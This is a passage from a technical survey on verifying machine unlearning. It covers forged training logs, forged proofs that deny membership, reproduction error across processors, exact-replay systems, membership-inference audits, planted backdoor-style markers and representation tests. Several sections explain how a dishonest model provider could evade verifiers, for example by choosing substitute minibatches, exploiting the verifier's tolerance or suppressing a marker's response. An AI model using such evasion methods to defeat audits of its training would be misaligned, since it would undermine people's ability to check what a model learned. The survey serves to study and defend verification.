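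A dishonest provider can exploit this without forging any step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, describe a provider that retrains without the forget set but picks minibatches whose effect resembles that of the deleted examples. Recomputing the steps reveals nothing wrong, because the provider did run them and no minibatch contains a deleted example. To detect the cheating, the verifier would need evidence about how the provider sampled the minibatches, such as a random seed that the provider couldn't choose.

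Any particular sequence of minibatches is extremely improbable, even in a genuine log, so a low probability is not enough to show that a log was forged. The verifier has to judge whether forging explains the sequence better than random sampling does.

Dixit and colleagues asked how rare suitable substitutes are. In the model $y=wx$ at $w=0$, the infinitely many substitutes for $(1,2)$ lie in a thin band around the curve $xy=2$, which narrows in proportion to the error the verifier allows. For linear regression and one-layer networks, they prove that the volume of substitutes shrinks at least this fast. For a wider class of models, they prove that the volume is at most a constant times $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted difference between gradients, $d$ is the number of input dimensions, and $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which changing an example barely changes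 its gradient. When $d$ is much larger than $r$, a randomly drawn example is very unlikely to be a suitable substitute.

They conclude that a forger must rely on highly atypical data, which statistical tests could identify. This seems right for a forger who has to invent examples, but less so for one who selects them from real data. The substitutes in the MNIST experiment were all ordinary training images. There are so many possible minibatches that many may be suitable, even if they are only a tiny fraction of the total. A test might have to look for unusual combinations of images, since each image could be normal on its own.

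### From one dataset to all datasets

Thudi and colleagues show that for any tolerance there is some dataset that another can forge. They argue in Corollary 2 that if unlearning is not well defined for one finite dataset, it is not well defined for finite datasets in general.

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a training log always identifies the data behind it, but some logs may still do so. To cast doubt on a particular provider's log, a critic would have to show that someone could forge that log, or at least one from a very similar training run.

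Theorem 3 doesn't show this, because it forges a larger dataset that contains the original. The proof adds new examples until the minibatches are large enough. If a provider has already trained on 60,000 images with minibatches of 1,000, the theorem gives it no substitutes for its existing log. The substitutes also come from a dataset that shares nothing with the larger one, whereas a deletion request normally leaves most of the training data in place. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that they proved that forgeable datasets exist but didn't find out what those datasets look like.

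The theorem starts with a tolerance and then finds a dataset that a forger can imitate at that tolerance. A stricter tolerance may require a different, larger dataset, so the theorem doesn't provide one that works at every tolerance. A verifier can therefore rule out more substitutes for a given log by lowering the tolerance, until it reaches the level of reproduction error. A log that fits two datasets may still exclude many others, so the proof supports a weaker claim than the one Thudi and colleagues make, which is that the logs carry no information about which dataset the provider used, whatever the tolerance.

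*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) treats the theorem as stronger than it is. It omits the condition that the forged dataset contains the original, and it describes the original and forged training trajectories as identical. The recorded checkpoints are identical, but the substituted minibatches reproduce them only within the tolerance. The paper concludes that a provider could falsify a claim of either exact or approximate unlearning. This is a fair warning about using logs as evidence, but it doesn't show that the distributional definitions contradict themselves.

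The MNIST experiment is closer to an ordinary deletion than the theorem is, because the forger removes one image and searches the rest of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues still call this kind of forging unrealistic because it leaves the weights unchanged. A verifier who handled several deletion requests would receive the same checkpoints every time, which honest retraining would almost never produce. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a forgery that also changes the checkpoints.

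Their objection holds when a provider faces a verifier who keeps old logs. It does not refute the conceptual argument, because the unchanged model would still satisfy a definition of unlearning based on reachable weights, however suspicious it looked. That is a reason to abandon such a definition, as researchers who compare distributions already have.

### What the argument leaves standing

In their 2021 paper, Thudi and colleagues declare the existing approaches to approximate unlearning invalid, but they accept that certified methods, such as the Newton correction of Guo and colleagues, provide rigorous guarantees. They add that someone must verify that the provider used the certified procedure. They make the same point about differential privacy.

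A credible claim therefore requires both a procedure known to remove the data's influence and evidence that the provider ran it correctly. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) requires the provider to give a cryptographic proof that it ran an agreed algorithm. That algorithm may be approximate, such as amnesiac unlearning, which leaves the deleted example's indirect effects in place. The proof would then be valid even though some of the example's influence remained. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) instead starts from SISA, whose guarantee is exact, and uses secure hardware to attest to the retraining.

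Thudi and colleagues did not think verified computation alone would be enough. It can show which examples a provider used in a step, but the provider could find its substitutes first and then run the verified computation on them. Forbidding changes to an existing log wouldn't help either, because the provider could create a new one. They suggest a verifier may also need control over where the training data comes from. They leave open whether restrictions on training could rule out forging.

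Alkhatib and colleagues propose replacing proofs of what a model trained on with guarantees about its outputs, for example that it reveals a user's private information at most 1% of the time. Anyone with suitable test data could check such a guarantee, and there would be no log to forge. But a person may object to the use of their data even if the model never reveals it, and Alkhatib and colleagues admit that output guarantees alone may not satisfy data-protection law. They also concede that a trusted third party might be able to detect forgeries, so their proposal depends more on a separate argument, that even an honestly retrained model can produce the outputs people wanted to prevent.

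According to *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026), the field still has no accurate and widely applicable way to verify unlearning. Whether training logs can serve as proof depends largely on how strict a verifier can be. Thudi and colleagues don't claim that their forged steps would pass every check. They accept that a verifier might use a scheme that defeats all known forgeries, though they expect forgers to improve in response. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forgeries can be detected when the verifier tolerates no more error than arises from reproducing honest training.

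## Whether forged training logs can be detected

A forged log passes only if the verifier mistakes its errors for ordinary numerical noise. Thudi and colleagues measured their forging errors but not the errors that an honest recomputation would have produced. Later researchers disagree about how much error a verifier should allow, and that limit determines whether existing forgeries pass.

### Using a forged log to deny membership

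*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes how forged logs can also be used to contest membership inference. Suppose someone runs a membership inference test on a model and correctly concludes that their photograph was in the training data. The provider responds with a forged log in which no minibatch contains the photograph, which the paper calls a "proof of repudiation". In a court where the accuser bears the burden of proof, the provider only has to show that it could have obtained nearly the same model without the photograph, not that the photograph was absent.

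Forging a separate log for every training example would take far too much computation. At each step, Kong and colleagues instead divide the data into a few groups and look for a substitute minibatch that contains nothing from a whole group, so they can use it for every example in that group. They also let several examples share one log. With 50,000 examples, five groups, 200 candidate minibatches per search and ten examples per log, separate forgeries would take about 1,667 times as many gradient calculations as this method.

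They tried this on small image networks trained with minibatches of 100. For each deleted example, they checked whether membership inference tests gave the same verdicts on the original model and on the one that the substituted minibatches produced. The table shows the highest share of deleted examples for which a verdict changed. LiRA is Carlini and colleagues' test, which compares a model with shadow models.

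| Verdict on | MNIST, LiRA | MNIST, any test | CIFAR-10, LiRA | CIFAR-10, any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the deleted example | 0.08% | 1.31% | 0.63% | 12.4% |
| other training examples | 0.06% | 1.33% | 0.35% | 11.1% |
| held-out examples | 0.06% | 1.31% | 0.36% | 11.3% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that a provider could produce a valid denial for about 99% of examples in MNIST and 88% in CIFAR-10. But matching verdicts are weak evidence that forging worked, because a test that calls almost every example a non-member will give the same verdict on almost any two models. LiRA is meant to raise few false alarms, so it flags few examples. To distinguish good forging from weak testing, one would need the same rates for models honestly retrained without the example.

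The method fails for outliers. In logistic regression, the gradient for an example with features $x$ and label $y$ is

$$\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(w^\top x)-y\big)\,x$$

which is a multiple of the example's own features. If the deleted example has a feature that no other example has, no other gradient points in that direction. Kong and colleagues prove this for minibatches of one, but averaging doesn't help either, because an average of gradients that all lack the feature will lack it too. They point out that people who are poorly represented in a dataset, such as members of minority groups, therefore remain exposed to membership inference. For unlearning, the same limit works in the person's favour, since a provider will find it hardest to fake the deletion of unusual data.

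### Demanding an exact match

In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues count only an exact match as a forgery. They found conditions that a verifier can check efficiently on an actual checkpoint. If the conditions hold, no other set of training samples could have produced exactly the same weights at that step. The conditions held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled, including ones that earlier methods had classed as forgeable. The two results are compatible because the earlier methods accept small errors.

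In a talk summary, Baluta compares this property to collision resistance, the cryptographic property that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Baluta suggests courts could use the test when artists claim a company trained on their work.

Baluta and colleagues also found that small errors grow during training until the final models differ noticeably. This supports the earlier objection that a forged log can pass a check that allows small errors, even though training on its data would probably not have produced the final weights.

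Their verifier accepts no error. They argue that the computation is deterministic with the original random seeds, software and hardware, and that any discrepancy therefore indicates cheating.

### Comparing forging error with reproduction error

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (USENIX Security 2025), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues object that a verifier often can't obtain the original hardware. They propose allowing no more error than honest recomputation produces.

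Reproduction error arises because computers round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding the last two numbers first gives 0, because the format can't represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and their software often tests the speed of several methods for a calculation and picks the fastest. This auto-tuning can change the order of additions from one run to the next.

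Suliman and colleagues trained four models: a small network on census records (1,601 weights), LeNet on MNIST (61,706), a transformer on film reviews (657,758) and a larger image network on CIFAR-10 (about 5.7 million). They recomputed every recorded step ten times and kept the largest distance from the original checkpoint. With float32, the standard 32-bit number format, this reproduction error never exceeded about 0.000001, and neither model size nor minibatch size had a clear effect on it.

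They then ran the forging methods of Thudi, Kong and Zhang and their colleagues on the same kind of logs. When the forger had to replace a whole minibatch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest reproduction error, so a verifier could easily tell the two apart.

Replacing one example in a minibatch is easier, and is usually what a provider would need to do after a single deletion request. The forging error in this case ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the reproduction error. Low-loss examples produced the smallest errors because their gradients are small. Few examples have a low loss early in training, so good substitutes are scarce then.

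This gives the verifier an advantage that the average forging error hides, because every step that used the deleted example must pass. In the earlier example, where ten of 600 steps were altered, a verifier who rechecks 60 random steps has about a 65% chance of including at least one altered step. Rechecking the whole first epoch also takes 60 steps but is certain to include one, because each epoch uses every example once. It also covers the stage where forging is hardest. A provider could still evade this check by retraining honestly for the first epoch and cheating later, but it would then need new checkpoints for the rest of the log.

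The advantage is smaller with less precise numbers. Developers often train large models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. With this format, the largest reproduction error rose to 0.000066 for LeNet and to about 0.0006 for the CIFAR-10 network. Replacing a whole minibatch still produced errors about 100 times larger than the reproduction error. But when the forger replaced one example in 100, the forging error was sometimes only about ten times larger than the reproduction error, and sometimes just as small, in which case no tolerance can separate the two.

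### Choosing a tolerance across different processors

A verifier who knows the reproduction error can set the tolerance just above it. However, the error depends on both the processor that trained the model and the one that checks it. Suliman and colleagues measured this for LeNet, with minibatches of 100, on two graphics processors, an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100:

| Recomputed on | Auto-tuning on | Deterministic mode |
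|---|---|---|
| the same processor | 0.00000001 | 0 |
| the other processor | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 |

Deterministic mode fixes the order of operations on any one processor. This removes the error when the same processor is used, which supports Baluta and colleagues on that point. But the order can vary between processors, and in this experiment their results differed more with deterministic mode than without it.

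Suppose a verifier with an RTX 4090 observes errors of 0.00000001 and sets the tolerance at that level. An honest provider who trained on a V100 could then fail the check with an error 100 times the tolerance. The verifier could avoid this by raising the tolerance to 0.000001, but Thudi and colleagues reported forging errors at that level for LeNet with minibatches of 1,000. Those forgeries would fail the stricter check that is possible on matching hardware, but might pass the looser one needed when the hardware differs.

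The verifier could ask which processor the provider used and rent the same model. That should work for common hardware, but a dishonest provider has reason to name a processor that is hard to obtain or whose results are hard to reproduce. Suliman and colleagues think careful measurement is enough to detect existing forgeries, but they acknowledge that a verifier who can't measure errors across processors may choose badly.

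A fixed tolerance also allows another kind of attack. A provider that knows the tolerance in advance can record checkpoints so close together, with such a small learning rate, that almost any data would lead from one to the next within the tolerance. Suliman and colleagues note that a verifier may find such a small learning rate suspicious in itself.

### Exact replay of larger models

Researchers have recently tried to remove reproduction error, so that the verifier needs no tolerance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the provider compute with more precision than it needed, round the intermediate results and record how it rounded them. The verifier then rounded the same way, which reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA processor, for models of up to 117 million weights. However, the provider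 has to store all the rounding decisions.

Badash and colleagues leave the provider's training unchanged and simulate its processor. They used chosen test inputs to work out how NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication units add numbers. For each entry of a 16-by-16 multiplication, the Ampere generation adds eight products to the running total and then the other eight, while the Hopper generation adds all 16 at once. Their simulator, running on an ordinary processor, reproduced 100,000 random multiplications bit for bit. The verifier only needs to know which type of processor the provider used. The researchers have not yet built the simulator into the training of a complete model, and operations such as attention would need further work.

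Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went furthest in *OPEN-1B*, which describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They rewrote the arithmetic so that NVIDIA and Apple graphics processors and ordinary CPUs all give identical results, though this makes the computation somewhat slower. Anyone can replay a single step of the original cluster's training on one machine and compare every bit of the result. Replaying the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so they propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

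The system also restricts the choice of minibatches. A random seed and the list of training files determine the order of all the text. Removing a document shifts the text that follows it, so an honest run without the document would have different minibatches from that point on. A forger who replaced only one minibatch and kept the rest would violate the prescribed order, even if the replacement produced exactly the right weights. This protection works only if the provider can't change the ordering rule afterwards.

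In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested exact replay of fine-tuning on still larger models. They trained small add-on components for language models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using bfloat16, and replayed 2,100 steps with every bit matching. This required the same type of processor and the same software. On the 7-billion-weight model, the extra work during training increased the running time by 13.4% to 49.9%, depending on the length of the texts. Almost all of this increase came from making the calculations deterministic.

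These results make Baluta and colleagues' demand for zero error much more realistic than it was in 2023, even for bfloat16 training, where forging and reproduction errors had overlapped. But the results concern honest replay, not forgery. Xia and colleagues tested their audit on real models with false reports, altered learning rates and skipped updates, but not with substituted minibatches. The largest model in the forging experiments of Kong and Suliman and their colleagues had about 5.7 million weights, and OPEN-1B has roughly 280 times as many.

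Random checks can also miss a forged step in a large language model's training log. The model may train on a document only once, so a forger may have to alter only one step. The OLMo training stage that Banaei and colleagues studied had 23,852 steps. A verifier who recomputed a random 1% of them would have a 1% chance of checking the altered one. In the shorter runs that Xia and colleagues consider, ten random checks among 200 steps would have a 5% chance of including the bad step if there were only one, and a 41% chance of including at least one if there were ten.

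Xia and colleagues try to improve on random checks by first checking steps where the reported loss or the size of the update is unusual. In their 200-step tests with a 7-billion-weight model, this method ranked 9 of 15 steps with altered learning rates among the most suspicious 15% of steps, but only 1 of 15 steps with skipped updates. It would probably do little against a forged minibatch, because the forger keeps the original checkpoints, so the size of each update is exactly the same as in the genuine run.

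### Whether a deliberate search can find exact substitutes

If the verifier demands an exact match, the forger needs a substitute example that has the same effect on every weight. This is easy in the earlier toy model $y=wx$, where the examples $(1,2)$, $(2,1)$ and $(-1,-2)$ all have a gradient of $-2$ at $w=0$. Adding a bias, so that the model becomes $y=wx+b$, makes the three examples distinguishable. With both parameters at zero, the gradient for $w$ is still $-2$ for each example, but the gradient for $b$, which is the prediction minus the correct answer, is $-2$, $-1$ and $2$. Dividing the gradient for $w$ by the gradient for $b$ gives the inputs, $1$, $2$ and $-1$.

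Suliman and colleagues prove a similar result for fully connected classification networks. If each minibatch contains one example with an ordinary class label, two different examples can't produce the same gradient. Larger minibatches are different, because errors in one example can cancel errors in another. Let $d$ be the number of input values per example, $b$ the number of examples in the minibatch and $d_1$ the number of units in the first hidden layer. They prove that infinitely many altered minibatches give exactly the same gradient whenever

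$$db > d_1(d+b)$$

The left side of the inequality counts the input values that the forger can change. The right side counts the conditions that the changes must satisfy to keep the first layer's outputs and gradients the same. For 32 MNIST digits and a network with eight hidden units, the forger can adjust 25,088 pixel values and must satisfy only 6,528 conditions. Suliman and colleagues constructed a forged minibatch for this case, with an error of about 0.0000001. The inequality can hold only if the hidden layer has fewer units than both the number of pixels in an image and the number of examples in the minibatch, so it doesn't cover wide networks.

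However, the altered digits may not be valid images, because pixels have to be whole numbers from 0 to 255 and the equations give arbitrary decimals. Rounding them would generally spoil the exact match. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a valid solution and conjecture that it may be computationally infeasible. An earlier paper, *Data Forging Is Harder than You Think*, used gradient-based optimisation to search for substitutes directly, but also left large errors. For data that can take almost any value, such as sensor readings, a validity check would exclude far fewer forgeries.

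Dixit and colleagues proved that the volume of possible substitutes is at most a constant times $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, $d$ is the number of input values, and $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which changing an example barely affects its gradient. In linear regression $r$ is 2, so for inputs the size of an MNIST image ($d = 784$) the exponent is 391. Making the tolerance ten times stricter then divides the bound by $10^{391}$.

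This rarity is a serious obstacle to the forgers described so far, who draw a few hundred random minibatches and keep the best. It probably helps explain why Suliman and colleagues found such large forging errors. But a forger can still find a rare substitute easily if it can be calculated. In the toy model without a bias, the exact substitutes for $(1,2)$ at $w=0$ lie on the curve $xy=2$. The curve has no area, so a random draw would almost never land on it, but anyone can choose $x=4$ and calculate that $y$ must be 0.5. Suliman and colleagues likewise obtained the altered MNIST minibatch by solving equations, on a larger scale. Dixit and colleagues allow the forger to choose points anywhere in the space, so their bound describes how rare substitutes are, not how much work it takes to find one.

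The bound is also weakest for the examples that are easiest to forge. Once a network classifies a digit with near certainty, its gradient is close to zero, and changing most of the pixels a little will probably keep it there. Then $r$ is close to $d$, and the exponent is small. Dixit and colleagues give an example of a loss where two points very far apart have almost the same gradient, because neither has much effect. Even under bit-for-bit replay, a forger can swap one example for another without changing the checkpoint if both have gradients so small that they vanish in rounding at every weight. The forger would still have to match the deleted example's larger gradients from early in training, if the model trained on it then.

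The simplest version of the statistical tests suggested by Dixit and colleagues doesn't work. Kong and colleagues counted how often each image appeared in their forged logs and found that the frequencies were at least as even as in ordinary training. A verifier could instead require every recorded example to belong to the original dataset. A forger would then have to search among real examples instead of inventing data by solving equations, which makes the rarity of substitutes a much greater obstacle.

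### What the verifier needs to have

All three replies depend on the verifier having the training log. To check that no training step used data from the forget set, the verifier needs the record of every step, and recomputing all the steps takes about as much work as training the model.

The log also contains the rest of the training data, which may be private. A provider might therefore show it only to a regulator or a court, or use cryptographic proofs that keep the data hidden, as *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes. A provider that never recorded its minibatches has no such log to show.

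Someone who has only the finished model, such as a person who downloads published weights, can't use any of these checks. They have the last checkpoint but not the one before it, so they can't recompute a training step or measure the forging error.

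## What tests on a finished model can show

Someone who has only the finished model can query it and, if they have the weights, examine its internals. If a membership inference test detects the forget set after a claimed deletion, that is evidence against the claim. If the test detects nothing, the provider may have removed the data, or the test may be too weak to find it.

### How much a negative result is worth

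Bayes' rule shows how far each result should move a verifier. Let $\pi$ be the verifier's initial probability that a document still influences the model. Let $t$ be the share of such documents that the test catches and $f$ the share of other documents that it wrongly flags. After a negative result, the probability becomes

$$\Pr[\text{kept}\mid\text{negative}]=\frac{\pi(1-t)}{\pi(1-t)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

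In the OLMo experiment, the main test caught 3.8% of new documents at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A verifier who starts at 50% should move to 79% after a positive result but only to 49.3% after a negative one. With the refined score, which caught 31.4%, the figures are 97% and 41%.

Testing many documents together helps a lot. If the provider kept all 1,000 documents in a forget set, the main test should flag about 38 of them, compared with about ten if it removed them all. If the verdicts are independent, chance would rarely move either count by more than 20, so a count near ten would be good evidence that the provider had not kept everything. The provider could still have kept 50 documents, because that would add only one or two flags.

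These calculations need a reliable false-alarm rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can measure this rate properly for a large model trained on web data. Measuring it would require models that had never trained on the document but were otherwise the same, and an outsider doesn't know the exact training data and can't afford to retrain. Testing other documents instead only partly solves the problem, since they may differ from the deleted one in topic or date.

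Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests also often give false alarms on examples that merely resemble training data. They describe a court case in which the accused company discredits an auditor by showing how often the test fails on such examples. Records similar to a deleted one usually stay in the training data, so the test might flag the deleted record even if the provider had retrained from scratch.

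A model can also reveal that a record was in its training data without keeping the influence that unlearning is meant to remove. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) separates privacy (whether an attacker can tell that a record was once in the training data) from efficacy (whether the provider has removed it). For example, gradient ascent can leave a model with an abnormally high loss on a deleted photograph. The model no longer classifies the photograph correctly, but an attacker can tell from the loss that someone tried to delete it.

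### Tests on the model's answers

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, divide tests into those that examine a model's behaviour and those that examine its parameters. They warn that a model can pass one test and fail another, so a provider may report only the tests it passed. A model with an even chance of passing each of five independent tests has a 97% chance of passing at least one. A verifier should therefore choose the tests before seeing any results.

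The simplest behavioural test measures the model's accuracy on the forget set. This should match the accuracy of a model retrained without those examples, which may still be high if the examples are ordinary. A verifier without a retrained model has to estimate the target accuracy from similar examples that the provider never used.

In 2024, most membership inference evaluations of approximate unlearning applied the same decision rule to every example, for instance that a loss below some threshold indicates membership. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that such rules made approximate methods look better than they were.

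Suppose a model that never trained on two photographs has a loss of 0.1 on an easy one and 3 on a strange one. A second model trained on both, and an unlearning method then raises its loss on the easy photograph too far, to 3, but barely changes its loss on the strange one, which stays at 0.1. Both models produce the same two losses, so a test that applies one threshold to both photographs can't distinguish the models better than guessing. A tester who knows the normal loss for each photograph would notice both errors.

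Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 to learn how models normally respond to each example. They then ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per network, with 200 images from a single class in each set. For every image, they compared 128 models that had unlearned it with 128 that had never trained on it.

Without any unlearning, the shared rule and the per-example test were both right over 78% of the time. After unlearning with either of the two best methods, the shared rule was right less than 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The per-example test beat guessing by two to three times as many percentage points. The methods ranked similarly under both tests, so the shared rule, which takes less compute, could still help a developer choose between them.

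Unlearning also made some photographs easier to detect, including ones that nobody had asked to delete. One method, which combined gradient ascent with ordinary training, made nearly 70% of the remaining images easier to detect. Many methods train further on the remaining data, which can make the model memorize it more strongly.

Hayes and colleagues found the same weakness in PaLM 2, a language model they fine-tuned on ordinary prompts and 300 invented examples. The invented examples were random strings, private details about fictional people and false answers. When they tried to make the model unlearn the private details or the false answers, the per-example test stayed at least 80% accurate. The random strings were hardest to detect after two passes of unlearning, but by the tenth they were as easy to detect as before. A provider would have to stop unlearning at a different point for each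 kind of data, and perhaps for each example.

The results also varied by chance. The researchers produced 100 models that had unlearned one photograph, varying only the order of the minibatches. The test missed the photograph in ten of them. If false alarms were equally common, a negative result would lower an initial probability of 50% to 10%, which is far more informative than the OLMo test. But a real provider submits only one model, and it could run its unlearning method several times and submit a version that passes.

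Besides access to the model, the per-example test requires the verifier to know the provider's training and unlearning procedures and to have enough similar data to run them many times. The provider must also answer the verifier's queries with the same model it uses for everyone else.

### Turning correct guesses into a bound

Membership inference can also test an unlearning algorithm's numerical guarantee. In their July 2026 audit, Sarmasarkar and colleagues use it to try to guess which half of the candidate data the algorithm has unlearned.

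The simplest case has two candidate photographs. The auditor trains on one, chosen by coin flip, and unlearns it. If the algorithm satisfies the definition of approximate unlearning with $\delta=0$, each of the two possible results is within a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ of the same retrained distribution. They are therefore within a factor $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of each other, and the chance of guessing the photograph correctly is at most

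$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+1}$$

If a provider claims that $\varepsilon=0.1$, nobody should be able to guess right more than 55% of the time. A true success rate of 95% would mean that $\varepsilon$ was at least 1.47. The auditor sees only a limited number of guesses, so the published bounds allow for luck and hold with 95% confidence.

For methods without a guarantee, the researchers used 4,500 candidate images from CIFAR-100. In each test run the auditor named 1,500 images as included and 1,500 as excluded, and made no guess about the rest. The forget set was either random or drawn from classes that barely overlapped with the remaining data. They also tested a small text model on speeches from Shakespeare's plays. The table shows the smallest $\varepsilon$ consistent with the guesses:

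| Unlearning method | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the remaining data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then further training | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Alternating ascent and descent | about 100 | 0 | 0.17 to 13.2 |
| Hessian-based correction | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

The figures for alternating steps come from the version with one ascent step after every ordinary step. With one ascent step after every four ordinary steps, the bound for separate classes rose from 0 to 66.

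The Hessian-based method is proven to unlearn only when the loss is convex, and the network's loss was not. The method's bound of 142.5 was the largest of all. A provider could truthfully cite the theorem even though it doesn't apply to the provider's model.

The low figures are harder to interpret. For the noisy method of Koloskova and colleagues, the bound was about zero even when the researchers weakened the claimed guarantee to $\varepsilon=100{,}000$, which is essentially no guarantee. Either the method removes data far better than its proof guarantees, or the audit is too weak to detect what remains.

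The small size of the test is part of the explanation. For this method, the auditor divided the candidate data into only six batches, because the noise hides the effect of smaller ones. There are 20 ways to choose three batches out of six, so even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would give a bound in the single digits, which is too low to refute a claim of 100,000. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used another version of the test for simple convex losses, and those bounds came much closer to the claimed values.

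The conversion from guesses to $\varepsilon$ also assumes that $\delta=0$, but certified methods normally allow a small positive $\delta$. With 4,500 candidates, even a $\delta$ of one in ten billion makes the formula useless. The large bounds therefore formally refute only guarantees with $\delta=0$. An auditor who can identify so many of the deleted images still has good reason to doubt the method.

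For this audit, the auditor needs the provider's algorithms, initial weights and data order to make the models being tested. The audit can expose a bad algorithm, but it can't show whether the provider used a good one on the released model.

### Markers planted before training

Membership inference is weak partly because ordinary data leaves faint traces. Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, proposed that users mark their data before handing it over, so that it leaves a strong trace. The published version calls the system Athena.

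A user picks a secret pattern, such as four particular pixels, and a target label, such as "frog". The user adds the pattern to some photographs and labels them all "frog", whatever they show. A model trained on them learns to answer "frog" whenever the pattern appears, while its other answers hardly change. After asking for deletion, the user sends new photographs with the pattern and counts the "frog" answers.

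On CIFAR-10, 5% of users marked half their photographs. A model trained on a user's data gave the target label for 95.7% of marked test images, and one trained without it did so for 7.8%. Suppose the user sends 30 marked images and accuses the provider if at least nine produce the target label. An honest provider would be falsely accused about three times in 10,000. A provider that had kept the data would escape accusation with probability about $4\times10^{-24}$.

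Sommer and colleagues also tested a provider that kept the data but tried to remove hidden patterns with a standard defence. The model then assigned the target label to 75.9% of marked images, and the provider's chance of escaping detection rose to about one in seven million. A verifier who initially thought this kind of provider and an honest one equally likely could still be almost certain, after a negative result, that the provider was honest.

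That precision depends on the provider behaving in one of the ways the calculation covers. The provider might instead suppress the model's response to the marker and keep everything else the model learned from the user. The provider would then pass the test, because the test measures only the marker's influence. Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that later work showed dishonest providers can defeat such verification.

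The scheme also requires users to control their data before training and have enough of it for the model to learn the pattern. They must query the model anonymously, since otherwise the provider could answer each user's queries with a separate model trained without that user's data. Later training can also weaken the model's response to the pattern, so users should check that the model still responds to it just before they request deletion. The scheme does not help someone whose photographs a company collected from the web without asking.

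A provider could instead add an audit signal when it deletes data. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* defines auditability as how well a comparison of the original and unlearned models separates the forget set from the remaining data. None of eleven existing methods combined auditability with good forgetting, good performance on other data and resistance to membership inference. A signal that identifies the deleted data to an auditor can also identify it to an attacker, so the paper proposes strengthening the signal inside the model and hiding it from ordinary users. The signal would show that the provider had treated the forget set differently, but the provider could produce it without removing all of the data's influence.

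### Looking at internal representations

Tests on a model's answers depend on those answers reflecting what the model has learned. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, published by Lei Zhou, Youwen Zhu and Rongke Liu in November 2026, examined what happens when a provider manipulates the answers. The researchers produced answers typical of an unlearned model without changing its internal representations, which are the numbers a network computes for an input on the way to its answer.

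Three output tests were based on accuracy, membership inference and the difference between the old and new models' predictions. The deception passed them in an average of 97.0% of trials for requests to delete a whole class and 97.7% for requests to delete individual examples. For class deletions on CIFAR-100, 94.8% of the deceptive submissions and 92.8% of the honestly retrained models passed the membership test, so a pass was no evidence of unlearning when the alternative was this deception.

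The researchers' own test compares representations in the original and the submitted model. For each deleted example, it measures:

- whether different units in the network become active;
- how far the example's representation has moved;
- whether the same other examples are still its nearest neighbours;
- how closely it still resembles other examples of its class.

Further training can change all four measures without removing anything. The test therefore compares the deleted examples with an equal number of retained ones, then shuffles the labels "deleted" and "retained" many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. The claim passes if the difference exceeds that level on at least two of the four measures.

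Averaged over three image datasets and six unlearning methods, the test correctly accepted 98.9% of class deletions and 94.9% of example deletions. It rejected 99.5% and 99.8% of the deceptive submissions, respectively. It also rejected most models that had unlearned the wrong data or had been trained further on the data they were supposed to forget.

However, "correct" here means that the test detected that someone had run an unlearning method. One of the six methods, amnesiac unlearning, leaves some of the deleted data's indirect effects in place, yet it passed the test for about 98% of class deletions. Passing is evidence that the model's representation of the requested data has changed, but it doesn't show how much of the data's influence remains.

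A provider that deleted only three quarters of the requested data would usually pass the test. When the researchers retrained CIFAR-10 models with the remaining quarter still in the training set, the test accepted 84% of class deletions and 65% of example deletions.

The test requires the original model, the forget set and some of the retained data. The verifier runs the original and submitted models in software that must report their internal activity faithfully, and must separately confirm that the submitted model is the one the provider offers to the public. Zhou, Zhu and Liu's method does not cover this last step.

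They argue that faking the internal changes would not be worth the computation, because a provider would probably have to carry out the unlearning first to learn what to imitate. That argument is good against a provider that wants to save computation, but weaker against one that wants to keep what the model learned from the data. The high rejection rates are also for submissions whose representations had not changed, so they don't show how often the test would reject a model trained specifically to pass it.

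### What access to the weights adds

A verifier who has the model's weights can run the model on their own computer, so the provider can't alter the answers during the test or misreport the model's internal activity. The verifier can also run every test described so far that doesn't require retraining, but still needs evidence that the public service uses the same weights.

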